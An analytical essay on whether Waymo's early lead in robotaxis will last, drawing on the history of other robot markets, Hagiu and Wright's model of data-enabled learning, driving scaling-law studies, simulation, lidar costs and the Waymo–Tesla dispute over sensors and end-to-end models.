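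Universal Robots is still one of the largest cobot makers, but it has stopped growing. Its American owner, Teradyne, reported robotics revenue of about $403 million in 2022 and $365 million in 2024, most of it from Universal Robots. Weak demand from factories explains part of the decline, so the decline alone doesn't show how much revenue was lost to Chinese competition.

Boston Dynamics had a much longer technical lead and earned less from it. The company started in 1992, and its videos of walking and jumping robots made it famous long before it sold anything. Its first commercial robot, the four-legged Spot, went on general sale in 2020 for about $75,000. The next year Unitree, from Hangzhou, offered a much smaller four-legged robot for $2,700. Spot carries more and can inspect industrial sites by itself, but Unitree's lower price let it sell to universities and hobbyists, a market Boston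 Dynamics had not served.

The same thing is happening with humanoids. Boston Dynamics earned a reputation by being first to make a robot walk well, but it also showed its followers what was possible. It unveiled the first version of its humanoid, Atlas, in 2013 and presented a version for sale in January 2026. By then Unitree and another Chinese company, AgiBot, had each delivered thousands of humanoids, and Unitree's cheapest cost about $6,000. Most of these robots went to researchers, schools and entertainers, so no company has yet shown that it can lead in humanoids that do useful factory work.

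### Which market do robotaxis resemble?

The four markets differ most in what customers lose by switching suppliers. Rivals eventually copied the hardware in all of them, though they took much longer with surgical robots.

| Market | Hardware imitation | Switching cost | Regulation | Service network | Result for the early leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuums | Fast | Very low | Light | Hardly needed | iRobot went bankrupt; its brand survives |
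| Camera drones | Fast, but DJI improved faster | Low | Light at first, then aimed at Chinese makers | Useful for professionals | Parrot and 3D Robotics lost; DJI still leads |
| Surgical robots | Slow | Very high | Strict | Essential | Intuitive still leads |
| Cobots | Fairly fast | Moderate | Moderate | Useful, often run by local installers | Universal Robots survives with little growth |
| Robotaxis | Moderate | Very low for passengers | Strict in many places | Essential | Undecided |

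For a new competitor, robotaxis look most like surgical robots. A company needs approval to run driverless cars in many places, and it needs depots, cleaners, mechanics and remote staff before it can serve a city. It also has to persuade people to trust its cars with their lives. These requirements slow entry. iRobot's rivals didn't face such delays, because they could ship robot vacuums to a retailer and start selling.

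To passengers, robotaxis look more like robot vacuums than surgical robots. Intuitive's customers paid for the machines and the training, so they would lose money by switching. Waymo's passengers pay only for each ride, so they have little reason to stay once a rival matches its service. They can also switch far more often than vacuum buyers, since people may take several taxis a week but replace a vacuum only every few years.

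Waymo also had less time than Intuitive before facing a new rival. Surgeons spent 14 years learning Intuitive's system before the company faced another important American competitor, while Waymo had less than two years before Cruise opened a rival service.

DJI may be the better model for what Waymo would have to do. Its customers could easily leave, but it kept them by offering a better product, year after year, at a price others could not match. Waymo would find this harder because it buys its vehicles from carmakers, while Tesla builds its own. In that respect Waymo is closer to iRobot, although it has a much richer owner and is in no danger of being taken over by a supplier over unpaid bills.

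The cheap Chinese competition that ruined iRobot is also less likely to reach Waymo in the United States, where rules adopted in January 2025 ban cars with Chinese automated-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year. Waymo has no such protection abroad, and companies like WeRide and Baidu are already competing for cities in the Gulf and Europe.

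## Does more driving data give the leader a lasting technical edge?

More driving data makes driverless software better, but the gains shrink as the data accumulates. A rival can also make up for missing data with larger models, better-chosen recordings and simulation. Waymo's clearest data advantage is the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has far fewer of those, but its customers have supervised billions of miles of driver assistance. Nobody has published a good measurement of how useful one kind of mile is compared with the other, so it is hard to say which company is ahead in data.

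### The learning loop

In data-enabled learning, a robotaxi company records its cars' trips, looks for situations they handled badly, and retrains the software. Better software lets the company open in more places and carry more passengers, whose trips produce more data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a largely automated version of this process. A program called the Critic searches real and simulated driving for mistakes, and other programs label the relevant recordings. Waymo then retrains its models and tests them in simulation before a safety review.

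The data feedback loop resembles a network effect, but rivals can usually get around it more easily. eBay's competitors couldn't buy its network of buyers and sellers, while a company that lacks data can often buy some or find a better algorithm. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, makes an exception for companies with unique customer data, which he considers rare.

The advantage from data also depends on whether it improves the product for all users or mainly for the person who generated it. Google Maps learns across users, so one driver's trip improves the traffic predictions for everyone. A smart thermostat learns mostly about its owner, who would have to teach a new one after switching brands. Robotaxis learn almost entirely across users. If Waymo's software gets better at handling flooded streets, every passenger benefits, including someone taking a first ride.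 An app can remember a passenger's favorite pickup spot, but few people would stay with a service for that. Data may therefore help Waymo offer a better ride, but it does little to keep existing passengers from switching.

### When can a rival with less data win?

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this kind of competition between an incumbent and an entrant, which compete on price in an endless series of periods. A product's value to customers has two parts. The standalone part, s, doesn't depend on data, and for a robotaxi it might include the comfort of the car. The learning part, f(N), rises with the firm's number of past customers, N, until it reaches a ceiling. Both firms have the same costs, and customers choose whichever product gives them more value for its price, so one firm makes all the sales in each period. Because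 every period has the same number of customers, N also measures how many periods the firm has made the sales in.

A firm may sell below cost today because the sales will make its product more valuable later. How far it is willing to cut its price depends on how much more it would earn in future by winning the current period than by losing it. Hagiu and Wright start from the point where both firms have learned all they can and work backward. They find that whichever firm wins the first period also wins all the others. The entrant wins if its standalone advantage is at least as large as the incumbent's learning advantage:

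s(entrant) − s(incumbent) ≥ L(incumbent) − L(entrant)

Here L is the average value of a firm's learning if it made every sale from now on, with later periods counting for less:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …]

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

Suppose each period of sales adds 1 unit of value, up to a ceiling of 10. The incumbent has already reached the ceiling, so its L is 10. The entrant starts at 0. If it won every period, its learning would be worth 0, then 1, then 2, up to 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted average of these values is 5.86, so the entrant needs a standalone advantage of 4.14. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early periods count for much less, so the average rises to 9.47 and an advantage of 0.53 is enough.

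The table adds three variations on the example. The incumbent is at its ceiling of 10 in all of them.

| Entrant's starting point | Entrant's ceiling | Advantage needed if δ = 0.9 | Advantage needed if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.14 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 15 | 2.85 | −3.85 |
| 0 | 8 | 4.87 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

If the firms could not compete on price, an entrant starting from 0 would need a standalone advantage of 10 to win its first customers. Price competition lowers this to 4.14, because the entrant can charge less at first and earn the money back later. With an advantage of 5, for example, its product would be 5 units worse than the incumbent's at the start, equally good after five periods, and 5 units better after ten.

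For patient firms, how much data can eventually improve a product matters more than who starts with more data. When the discount factor is 0.99, an entrant whose improvement can eventually reach 15 units wins even if it starts with no data and its standalone product is up to 3.85 units worse. An entrant whose improvement can reach only 8 units always needs a standalone advantage of more than 2 units, however patient it is.

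Much of the argument between Waymo and Tesla is about whose ceiling is higher. Waymo thinks that software like Tesla's, which turns camera images directly into driving commands, can't become safe enough to run a large driverless service. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi say that such systems will be able to reason like people. Tesla's software is like the entrant with a ceiling of 8 if Waymo is right, but it may be more like the one with 15 if Tesla is right.

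The discount factor depends on the speed of learning as well as on patience. At a given interest rate, it is closer to 1 for a period of a month than for a period of a year. If both firms learn faster, the entrant therefore benefits in this example, because it spends less time behind.

The model leaves out some features of the robotaxi market that affect how easily rivals can enter. No company has enough cars to serve every customer, so several can sell rides and learn at the same time. They can also learn from test drives before they have any customers. Both make entry easier than in the model. But the model also leaves out fixed costs, which make entry harder because a robotaxi company has to pay for cars and depots even when business is slow.

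Hagiu and Wright find the same thresholds when a product learns only about one user at a time. The winner then earns less, because customers expect switching to become harder and want a better price before they commit.

### What the last bit of accuracy is worth

Each period in the example adds the same amount of value, but many products improve quickly with data at first and then more slowly. A smart thermostat soon has enough data to predict when its owner likes the house to be warm. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright think this slowdown helps explain why Nest, the first company to make a smart thermostat, now has strong competitors.

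Driving software also learns the common situations first. It might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of data but need far more to reach 99 percent, let alone 99.99. A car that is right 99 percent of the time still needs a human driver. Hagiu and Wright point out that more data may add little economic value until accuracy is very close to 100 percent, when a small further improvement makes the technology safe enough to use widely.

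A data lead is worth most when one company can remove the driver and its rivals can't, as was the case for Waymo for much of the past six years. It is worth less once the rivals can too. Hagiu and Wright prove a version of this for two firms with the same learning curve, provided both are on its rising part. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, a lead of five periods is worth 2.82 units when the firms are at 5 and 0, but only 1.31 when they are at 10 and 5. Tesla and Zoox now carry passengers without drivers, though in fewer places than Waymo, so Waymo's lead has probably already lost some of its value.

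### What the scaling studies found

To estimate how close real driving software is to a ceiling, researchers train similar models with different amounts of data and computing power, measure their errors, and fit a curve to the results. This curve, called a scaling law, is often a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

In one of the largest of these experiments, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers trained 84 models to predict how the Waymo car and nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous five. The models used the positions and speeds of road users, the state of the traffic lights, and a map, but no camera images. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven manually by safety drivers. The researchers left out autonomous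 miles to keep the quality of the examples high.

One study of driving models examined how to divide extra computing power between a larger model and more data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44, so a company with ten times the compute would do best with a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.75 times as much data. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, and they needed much more data for their size. One possible reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common situations.

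The same exponents suggest that a company with far more data than its rivals gains little from the excess unless it also has far more computing power. To make the best use of ten times as many examples, it would need roughly 190 times the compute and a model 27 times as large, which the car's computer would have to run. This is a rough extrapolation beyond the range that Baniodeh and colleagues tested, and the uncertainty in the exponent alone means the compute needed could be anywhere from 100 to 430 times as much.

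Models trained with more compute also drove better in simulation. Each model controlled a simulated car in 30-second scenarios, and failed if it caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased. A model could fail just by driving much more slowly than a person, so the failure count doesn't measure safety alone.

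There were also signs that prediction error has a floor. Improvement slowed at the largest budgets, and a curve that levels off fit the results better than a simple power law. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. But the researchers suspect that most of the floor came from their experiment, which used a limited dataset, overlapping examples and a fairly sparse description of each scene. If so, a company with more varied data or richer inputs could do better.

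Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, found a sharper slowdown in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a model to plan a path directly from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the car's predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went. They then estimated how much more data the model would need to improve on its result at 8,192 hours.

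| Further reduction in error | Additional driving data needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

By the same curve, a company with ten times as much data as a rival with 8,192 hours would have an error only about 4 percent lower. Even that may overstate the gain, because when the researchers tested their method on results they already had, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that took 8,192. A 4 percent difference in average error could still matter if it came mostly from rare and dangerous moments, but the average doesn't show whether it did.

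Much of the slowdown came from the model's size. A model about 70 percent larger needed 63 percent less data to match the smaller one, around 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. A follower with a little over a third of the leader's data could therefore catch up by training a larger model, as long as the leader did not do the same.

Naumann and colleagues also had their models drive in a simulator, on highways with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road increased until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometer. They think part of the problem is that the models had seen few examples of how to recover after drifting toward the edge, because they learned from people who kept to their lanes. More ordinary driving adds few such examples.

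Waymo's researchers saw no such early plateau in simulation. The two teams used different models, inputs and simulators, so it isn't possible to say which of these led to the different results.

More recent work suggests that the point at which more data stops helping much depends heavily on the method. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares a diffusion planner, which generates a path by gradually refining random noise, with software that proposes a single path. The single-path software improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner was slightly worse with little data but kept improving at a steady rate throughout the tests. New methods therefore don't always favor followers, because a company with a large archive gains most from a method that keeps improving with more data.

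Better selection can also reduce the amount of data a company needs. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, the car was simply keeping to its lane 92 percent of the time. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, sorted clips into groups, for instance by city, and estimated how quickly adding clips from each group would stop helping. They then kept adding clips from whichever group they expected to help most. With 42 percent fewer clips, their model matched the driving score it got from the full dataset. The larger of their two datasets held only about 90 hours of driving, so the savings may be different for a company with millions of hours. Leaders can use the same technique, and they have more clips to choose from.

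### Customers' miles or driverless miles?

Tesla has much more data than Waymo if all miles count equally. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reports that Tesla customers had driven more than 10 billion miles by May 4, 2026 using its driver assistance, which the company calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In late April, they were driving about 29 million miles a day with it, twice as many as at the start of the year. At that rate, they match the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study in less than five hours.

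Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the company needed about 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving, but that number was not a clear threshold in practice. Tesla gave its first rides without a safety monitor in January, before it had reached 10 billion miles. More than two months after reaching that total, Tesla reported only a little over 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That is less than one unsupervised mile for every 26,000 supervised ones.

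Waymo argues that miles driven under human supervision can't replace driverless ones. It calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", meaning the hardest part is still ahead. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as a criticism of Tesla, which trains its software on data from its customers' supervised driving.

A human backup hides some of the software's mistakes. If a Tesla approaches a road crew and its owner takes the wheel early, Tesla can learn that the owner was uneasy and how a person drove past the crew, but not whether the software would have managed, gotten stuck or hit something. A driverless car has to deal with the situation itself, perhaps with remote help, and the recording shows what it did and how people reacted. Some situations also arise only when nobody is driving, such as a police officer trying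 to give instructions to an empty car.

Supervised miles are still valuable, especially for rare events. If a mattress fell off a truck ahead of the car once every 10 million miles, Tesla's customers would encounter one about three times a day at their April rate. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 6 million miles a week, would encounter one about every 12 days. Many of Tesla's recordings would also show how a person avoided the mattress. Waymo's scaling study used this kind of human driving, though its drivers were trained safety drivers. Supervised miles seem better for teaching software how people handle unusual events, while driverless miles seem better for finding the mistakes the software still makes.

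Tesla can't turn all its miles into better software. Dimlioglu and colleagues note that training on everything a company collects would be inefficient, since that can amount to hundreds of millions of hours. Most of those hours are ordinary driving. Tesla's advantage depends on how many unusual clips it can find in its recordings, which is much harder to estimate than the number of miles.

Companies can also learn from drivers who aren't their customers. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of other road users around Waymo's cars, then tested how well those models predicted the Waymo car's own path. Ten miles of watching others were about as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, so data from another company's cars might be less useful. Still, a firm with a small fleet can get some training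 value from the traffic its cars pass.

Tesla's progress so far suggests that supervised miles are useful, but not nearly as useful as driverless ones. Tesla was running driverless cars in six cities within 15 months of opening its service, which would have been difficult if its supervised miles were almost useless. But if those miles were nearly as good as driverless ones, Tesla should have overtaken Waymo long ago, unless something else was holding it back. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, although Waymo drove seven times as many nationally. This evidence shows that a company can begin driverless service with far less driverless experience than Waymo has, but not that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's.

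Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress driverless miles. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favor the company with the most testing and real-world data.

### Can simulation replace real miles?

Simulation could reduce the value of both companies' miles, because it lets a rival practice dangerous or rare events without waiting for them to happen. The simplest kind replays a recorded trip, but the other vehicles repeat their original movements whatever the software does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react, so if the simulated robotaxi brakes suddenly, the car behind it brakes too.

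Waymo relies heavily on simulation. In its list of lessons, it writes that no company can find every unusual case on the road, and that its Critic system has tens of billions of simulated miles to review.

Software that practices in a simulator can learn a lot from a small number of recordings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models trained with nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The first learned to imitate the recorded drivers, and its performance leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. The second used reinforcement learning, trying different actions in a simulator and learning from rewards and penalties. It used at most 10,000 scenes, or 25 hours of driving, yet it collided and left the road much less often than the first. One likely reason is that it made its own mistakes in training and had to recover from them,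 which the imitating model never did.

The test was easier than real driving because the researchers had to leave out scenes with traffic lights and overpasses. The average scores also did not show that, before near-collisions, the models often recognized the dangerous vehicle too late. The researchers found this by using the models' internal signals to estimate where each model predicted nearby vehicles would go. When they corrected the mistaken predictions inside the models, the planned paths became safer.

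A simulator also needs real data, because its designers have to know how people behave on the road. In Waymo's scaling study, some simulated road users replayed recorded movements and others had learned to imitate real road users. If simulated pedestrians are more cautious than real ones, software can do well in the simulator and still fail on the street. Waymo argues that driving with nobody in the car reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo's real miles may therefore make its simulated miles more useful, in which case simulation adds to its lead rather than removing it.

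Rivals may not need a comparable fleet to build a simulator, though. Some researchers are training models that generate realistic driving video. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) plans such a model with 9 billion parameters, the largest that fits on a single machine with four NVIDIA H100 chips. A small company could afford that machine, but the video may not be accurate enough to train a car to drive safely.

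Public datasets help rivals less than simulation does. According to Naumann and colleagues, the Waymo dataset that Jeon's team used contains 574 hours of driving, about 0.1% of the amount in Waymo's scaling study. Rivals can use it to develop new methods, but it can't replace a large archive.

Regulators could require a leader to share more of its driving data, but this would not always benefit passengers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, sharing helps the entrant catch up, which pushes the incumbent to offer customers a better deal. But an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer discounts now to collect its own. Customers can lose overall if those discounts would have been large.

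General-purpose AI models can also replace some experience on the road. Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to help interpret scenes outside its normal training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Waymo finds these models too slow to control a car in real time and too weak at spatial reasoning, so it still needs driving data. But they could reduce the number of unusual situations a fleet has to encounter itself, and Waymo's rivals can use similar models. Axios also concludes that rapid advances in AI could open a faster route to driverless cars than Waymo's.

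## How do rivals obtain comparable hardware and software?

Waymo's rivals can buy most of the parts of a driverless car, and they can learn many of its methods from published papers and former employees. Turning these into a service that works without a driver is much harder. Nvidia, Mobileye and Wayve each offer carmakers a nearly complete driving system, but by late 2026 none had been used in a large driverless service.

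### What imitation costs

The usual estimate of what a follower saves comes from a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that a legal imitation cost an average of 65 percent as much as the original and took 70 percent as long. The costs included research, prototypes, factories and the first marketing. The 65 percent covers all 48 products, patented or not, though people often quote it as a figure for patented products. For the 14 products that no one had yet imitated, the innovators estimated the cost.

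Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator's experience with related products had given it technical know-how that no patent disclosed.

Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and by only about 7 percent in electronics and machinery, the industries closest to driverless cars.

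Followers in driverless cars have saved some time, but not much more than Mansfield's average, and none skipped most of the work. Waymo took almost 12 years to get from the start of Google's project to a public driverless service. Cruise, founded in 2013, took a little over eight, or about 70 percent as long. Tesla, which began building its own system around 2016, took about nine, and Zoox, founded in 2014, took about 11. The starting dates are approximate, and each company built its own design rather than copying Waymo's.

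### Papers and people

Waymo publishes much of its research. Its scaling study, for instance, lets any rival estimate how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Waymo also gives researchers a public dataset, as Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI* mentions, though it is tiny compared with the company's own archive. Nvidia went further in January 2026 by releasing a driving model called Alpamayo, a simulator, and more than 1,700 hours of recordings.

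Research papers rarely cover the approaches that failed, but engineers know about them and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Lieberman and Montgomery cite later work by Mansfield, who found that detailed information about new products and processes tended to leak within a year of a product's introduction.

Former members of Google's car project founded several of its competitors. Chris Urmson, who had led the project, started Aurora with Sterling Anderson from Tesla's Autopilot program and Drew Bagnell from Uber's self-driving group, according to Fortune (2017). Other members of the Google project went to Uber and Tesla. 9to5Google cites a report that many people left because an unusual pay scheme had made them so much money. *How Google's self-driving car project accidentally spawned its robotic delivery rival* attributes the quick start of Nuro, which two of the project's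 engineers founded in 2016, to a cash windfall from Google.

California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so Google could do little to stop its engineers from working for rivals, though it could sue if they took documents. Anthony Levandowski left the project in 2016 to start Otto, a driverless-truck company, and quickly sold it to Uber. Quartz reported that Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files shortly before he quit.

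Waymo and Uber settled their trade secrets lawsuit in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million. Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, but denied that it had ever received or used any trade secrets.

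Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one document, an internal progress report, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted that he meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber. In August 2020 the judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

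Uber got little out of the Otto deal. It agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, having never opened a driverless service. Aurora has since concentrated on trucks, and Nuro now licenses its driving system to other companies instead of running taxis. Former Google engineers could start a rival company quickly, but their experience did not make it much easier to finish the product.

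### Cheaper lidar and computers

Waymo's lawsuit covered only hardware secrets, mostly about lidar, and such secrets have lost value as sensor prices have fallen. The prices below are approximate list prices or prices that the makers announced.

| Year | Sensor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2010 | Velodyne HDL-64E | $75,000 |
| 2014 | Velodyne Puck | $8,000 |
| 2018 | Velodyne Puck | $4,000 |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX | Under $200 |

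These sensors differ in capability, so the table exaggerates how much a robotaxi company saves. The HDL-64E had 64 lasers, while the Puck had 16. The HDL-64E also scanned in every direction, whereas the ATX, which Hesai designed for driver assistance, scans only forward. A robotaxi needs several lidars, some of them better than the ATX. American companies may also hesitate to buy from Hesai because the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

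Lidar became cheap largely because Chinese carmakers began putting it in ordinary cars. Hesai alone shipped about half a million units in 2024. Waymo had no such supplier when it started, so it designed its own lidar, and in 2017 it said this had cut the cost by about 90 percent. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar problem in chip-making equipment, where companies that entered a new generation early failed if other firms' components weren't ready. Waymo solved this problem by developing the components itself, an expense that a company starting today can mostly avoid.

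Car computers have also improved quickly. Nvidia's 2018 Xavier chip could do about 30 trillion operations a second. Its 2022 Orin chip could do 254 trillion, and its 2025 Thor chip about 1,000 trillion. When Pony.ai introduced its newest robotaxi in 2025, it said the computer cost 80 percent less than in the previous model and the lidars 68 percent less.

Waymo benefits from cheaper parts too. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras and four lidars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous one. But Waymo already paid for thousands of cars with the older equipment, while a rival that starts later can begin with cheaper equipment.

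### From hand-built modules to end-to-end models

Early driverless cars used a separate program for each task, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars or reading traffic lights. A planning program then used their results. Engineers could test each program alone, but each passed on only what its designers had thought to include. A pedestrian detector might report a woman's position and speed but leave out that she was looking at her phone.

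In end-to-end training, engineers connect the stages into one network and compare the path it outputs with an example of good driving. They use the difference to adjust every stage at once, including the one that processes the camera images. That stage can then learn to pass on any detail that improves the driving, even one no engineer listed.

Once a network learns directly from recorded driving, much of a pioneer's older work loses value, including hand-written rules, specialized detectors and the labels people made to train them. A company that starts later never has to build these. Waymo has gone through this change, and in its list of AI lessons it calls the old approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale and recommends fewer, larger models. Waymo's recordings and simulators remain useful because the newer models need them too.

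Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise rather than a switch to a pure end-to-end system. Engineers train the whole model together, as in an end-to-end system, but it also produces an explicit list of objects and a layout of the road, which other programs can check. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and another, trained with Gemini, handles unusual scenes.

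Waymo's full model is too large to run in a car, so the company uses it to train a smaller one that does the driving. A separate program in the car checks each path the smaller model generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Waymo and Tesla both rely on large trained networks, but they disagree about how much of the process engineers should be able to inspect and overrule. Axios reports that Waymo's doubts about pure end-to-end systems come from its own tests of them, and outsiders can't repeat those tests.

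Waymo has published one end-to-end model, EMMA. According to Fortune (2025), it took a lot of computing power to run, could handle only a few images at a time and did not use lidar or radar. Faster computers could solve the first two problems, so EMMA's limits don't show that every end-to-end system will fall short.

Detailed maps may lose value in the same way. Waymo uses them as a kind of memory, which helps in poor visibility and frees computing power for whatever has changed on the street. Some rivals consider such maps unnecessary, and if they are right, they can enter a new city with less preparation. Practice so far is mixed. eWeek's *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* describes Wayve, an end-to-end company, mapping London with dozens of cars. Mobileye builds its maps from data collected by customers' cars, so a follower can also get maps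 without sending out its own fleet.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla is unusual in relying only on cameras. Wayve, which like Tesla uses an end-to-end model, had radar and lidar on its cars in London. The Volkswagen vans that use Mobileye's system have 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to ArenaEV. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that all of Uber's partners combined cameras, radar and lidar. Sri (2025) reports that Khosrowshahi thought it would be very difficult to make a camera-only car much safer than a human driver in the near term, though it might be possible eventually.

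Different kinds of sensors can cover one another's weaknesses. Lidar measures shape and distance, even in the dark. Cameras capture signs and colors, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain or fog. Waymo told Axios that its models' perception was far better with all three than when engineers removed one or more. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that better AI can't recover what the sensors missed.

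Elon Musk replied to Khosrowshahi that extra sensors make a car less safe. He argued that if the lidar and the cameras disagree, the software may rely on the wrong one. He said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public less than three months later.

Sensor conflicts are an engineering problem, but a modern system doesn't have to choose one sensor over another. Waymo's model combines the readings before it identifies objects, so it can learn to rely less on cameras in glare and more on radar in fog. Waymo has since had a different kind of trouble on freeways. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall in which Waymo changed its software to recognize construction zones better and prioritize them over other hazards. The problem seems to be mostly one of interpreting the scene, and it isn't obvious that adding or removing a lidar would solve it.

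Musk has a stronger argument on cost and speed. Paxton (2026) points out in *Cybercab Scale-up* that Tesla uses fewer specialized sensors and designs its own cars and software, so it can change them faster than Waymo. If cameras prove good enough, Waymo will have spent heavily on equipment it didn't need.

In August 2026, Waymo extended the dispute from sensors to driver assistance as a whole with its "false summit" argument. Waymo said a company must design for driverless operation from the start and test on closed courses before it learns from driving with nobody in the car.

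Tesla had made the opposite case a few weeks earlier, on its July earnings call. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" proved the camera-only approach right and the "so-called experts" wrong. This is weak evidence, because Tesla decides what counts as notable and 380,000 miles are too few to show whether a system avoids the worst accidents. American drivers average roughly 80 million miles between fatal crashes.

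In October, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026). But Waymo has driven at least 27 times as many driverless miles as Tesla, so it would have hit more animals even if both companies' cars were equally good at avoiding them.

Tesla's driverless service in six cities shows that a company can start from driver assistance and remove the driver. We don't yet know whether Tesla can do this with thousands of busy cars. Lambert writes that Tesla's end-to-end updates often improve some things and make others worse. This is a known risk when one network handles all of the driving, because retraining it to fix one mistake can change how it drives in other situations.

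Even if Waymo is right about the technology, rivals such as Tesla and Wayve can earn money from supervised driving while they develop driverless systems. Tesla had 1.48 million subscriptions to its supervised system in the second quarter of 2026, 56 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*. Wayve has a deal to supply a supervised system to the carmaker Stellantis.

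### Buying the system from a supplier

A carmaker without its own driverless program can buy one. Tesla started this way, using technology from Mobileye, an Israeli company, from 2014 until it introduced its own in 2016, according to Asianet Newsable. Mobileye now supplies Volkswagen with a system whose modules also work in ordinary driver assistance, according to its announcement of the deal. Nvidia sells a package of computers, sensors and software. Pony.ai and other driverless taxi companies already use Nvidia's chips, but they wrote their own driving software. Wayve, a British start-up, raised $1.2 billion in February 2026 from investors that included Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis.

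Demonstrations give some evidence of how these systems compare with Waymo's. In a 90-day tour, Wayve drove one model through 90 cities without writing new code for any of them, according to TechRound. This is good evidence that the software can handle unfamiliar places, but little evidence of how often it fails. A car that needs a human to rescue it once every 10,000 miles could get through an impressive demonstration, but at that rate a fleet driving Waymo's 6 million miles a week would need 600 rescues in that time.

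A supervised taxi service is a harder test, because the company can't choose the passengers' routes and has to pick people up in ordinary traffic. But a human on board still deals with the failures. Only driverless service at scale shows that failures are rare and mild enough for a company to manage without anyone in the car.

| Supplier | Furthest stage reported | When driverless service may start |
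|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Public rides in London with an operator in every car, September 2026 | No date from the company; the government aims for 2027 |
| Mobileye | Tests in Los Angeles with safety operators, April 2026 | 2027 |
| Nvidia | Supervised driving in Mercedes-Benz cars, 2026 | From 2027, with Uber |

Wayve's London service began with fewer than 20 cars, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reported that London's transport authority had approved the cars as ordinary private-hire vehicles, and that neither Uber nor Wayve had the separate permit needed to remove the driver.

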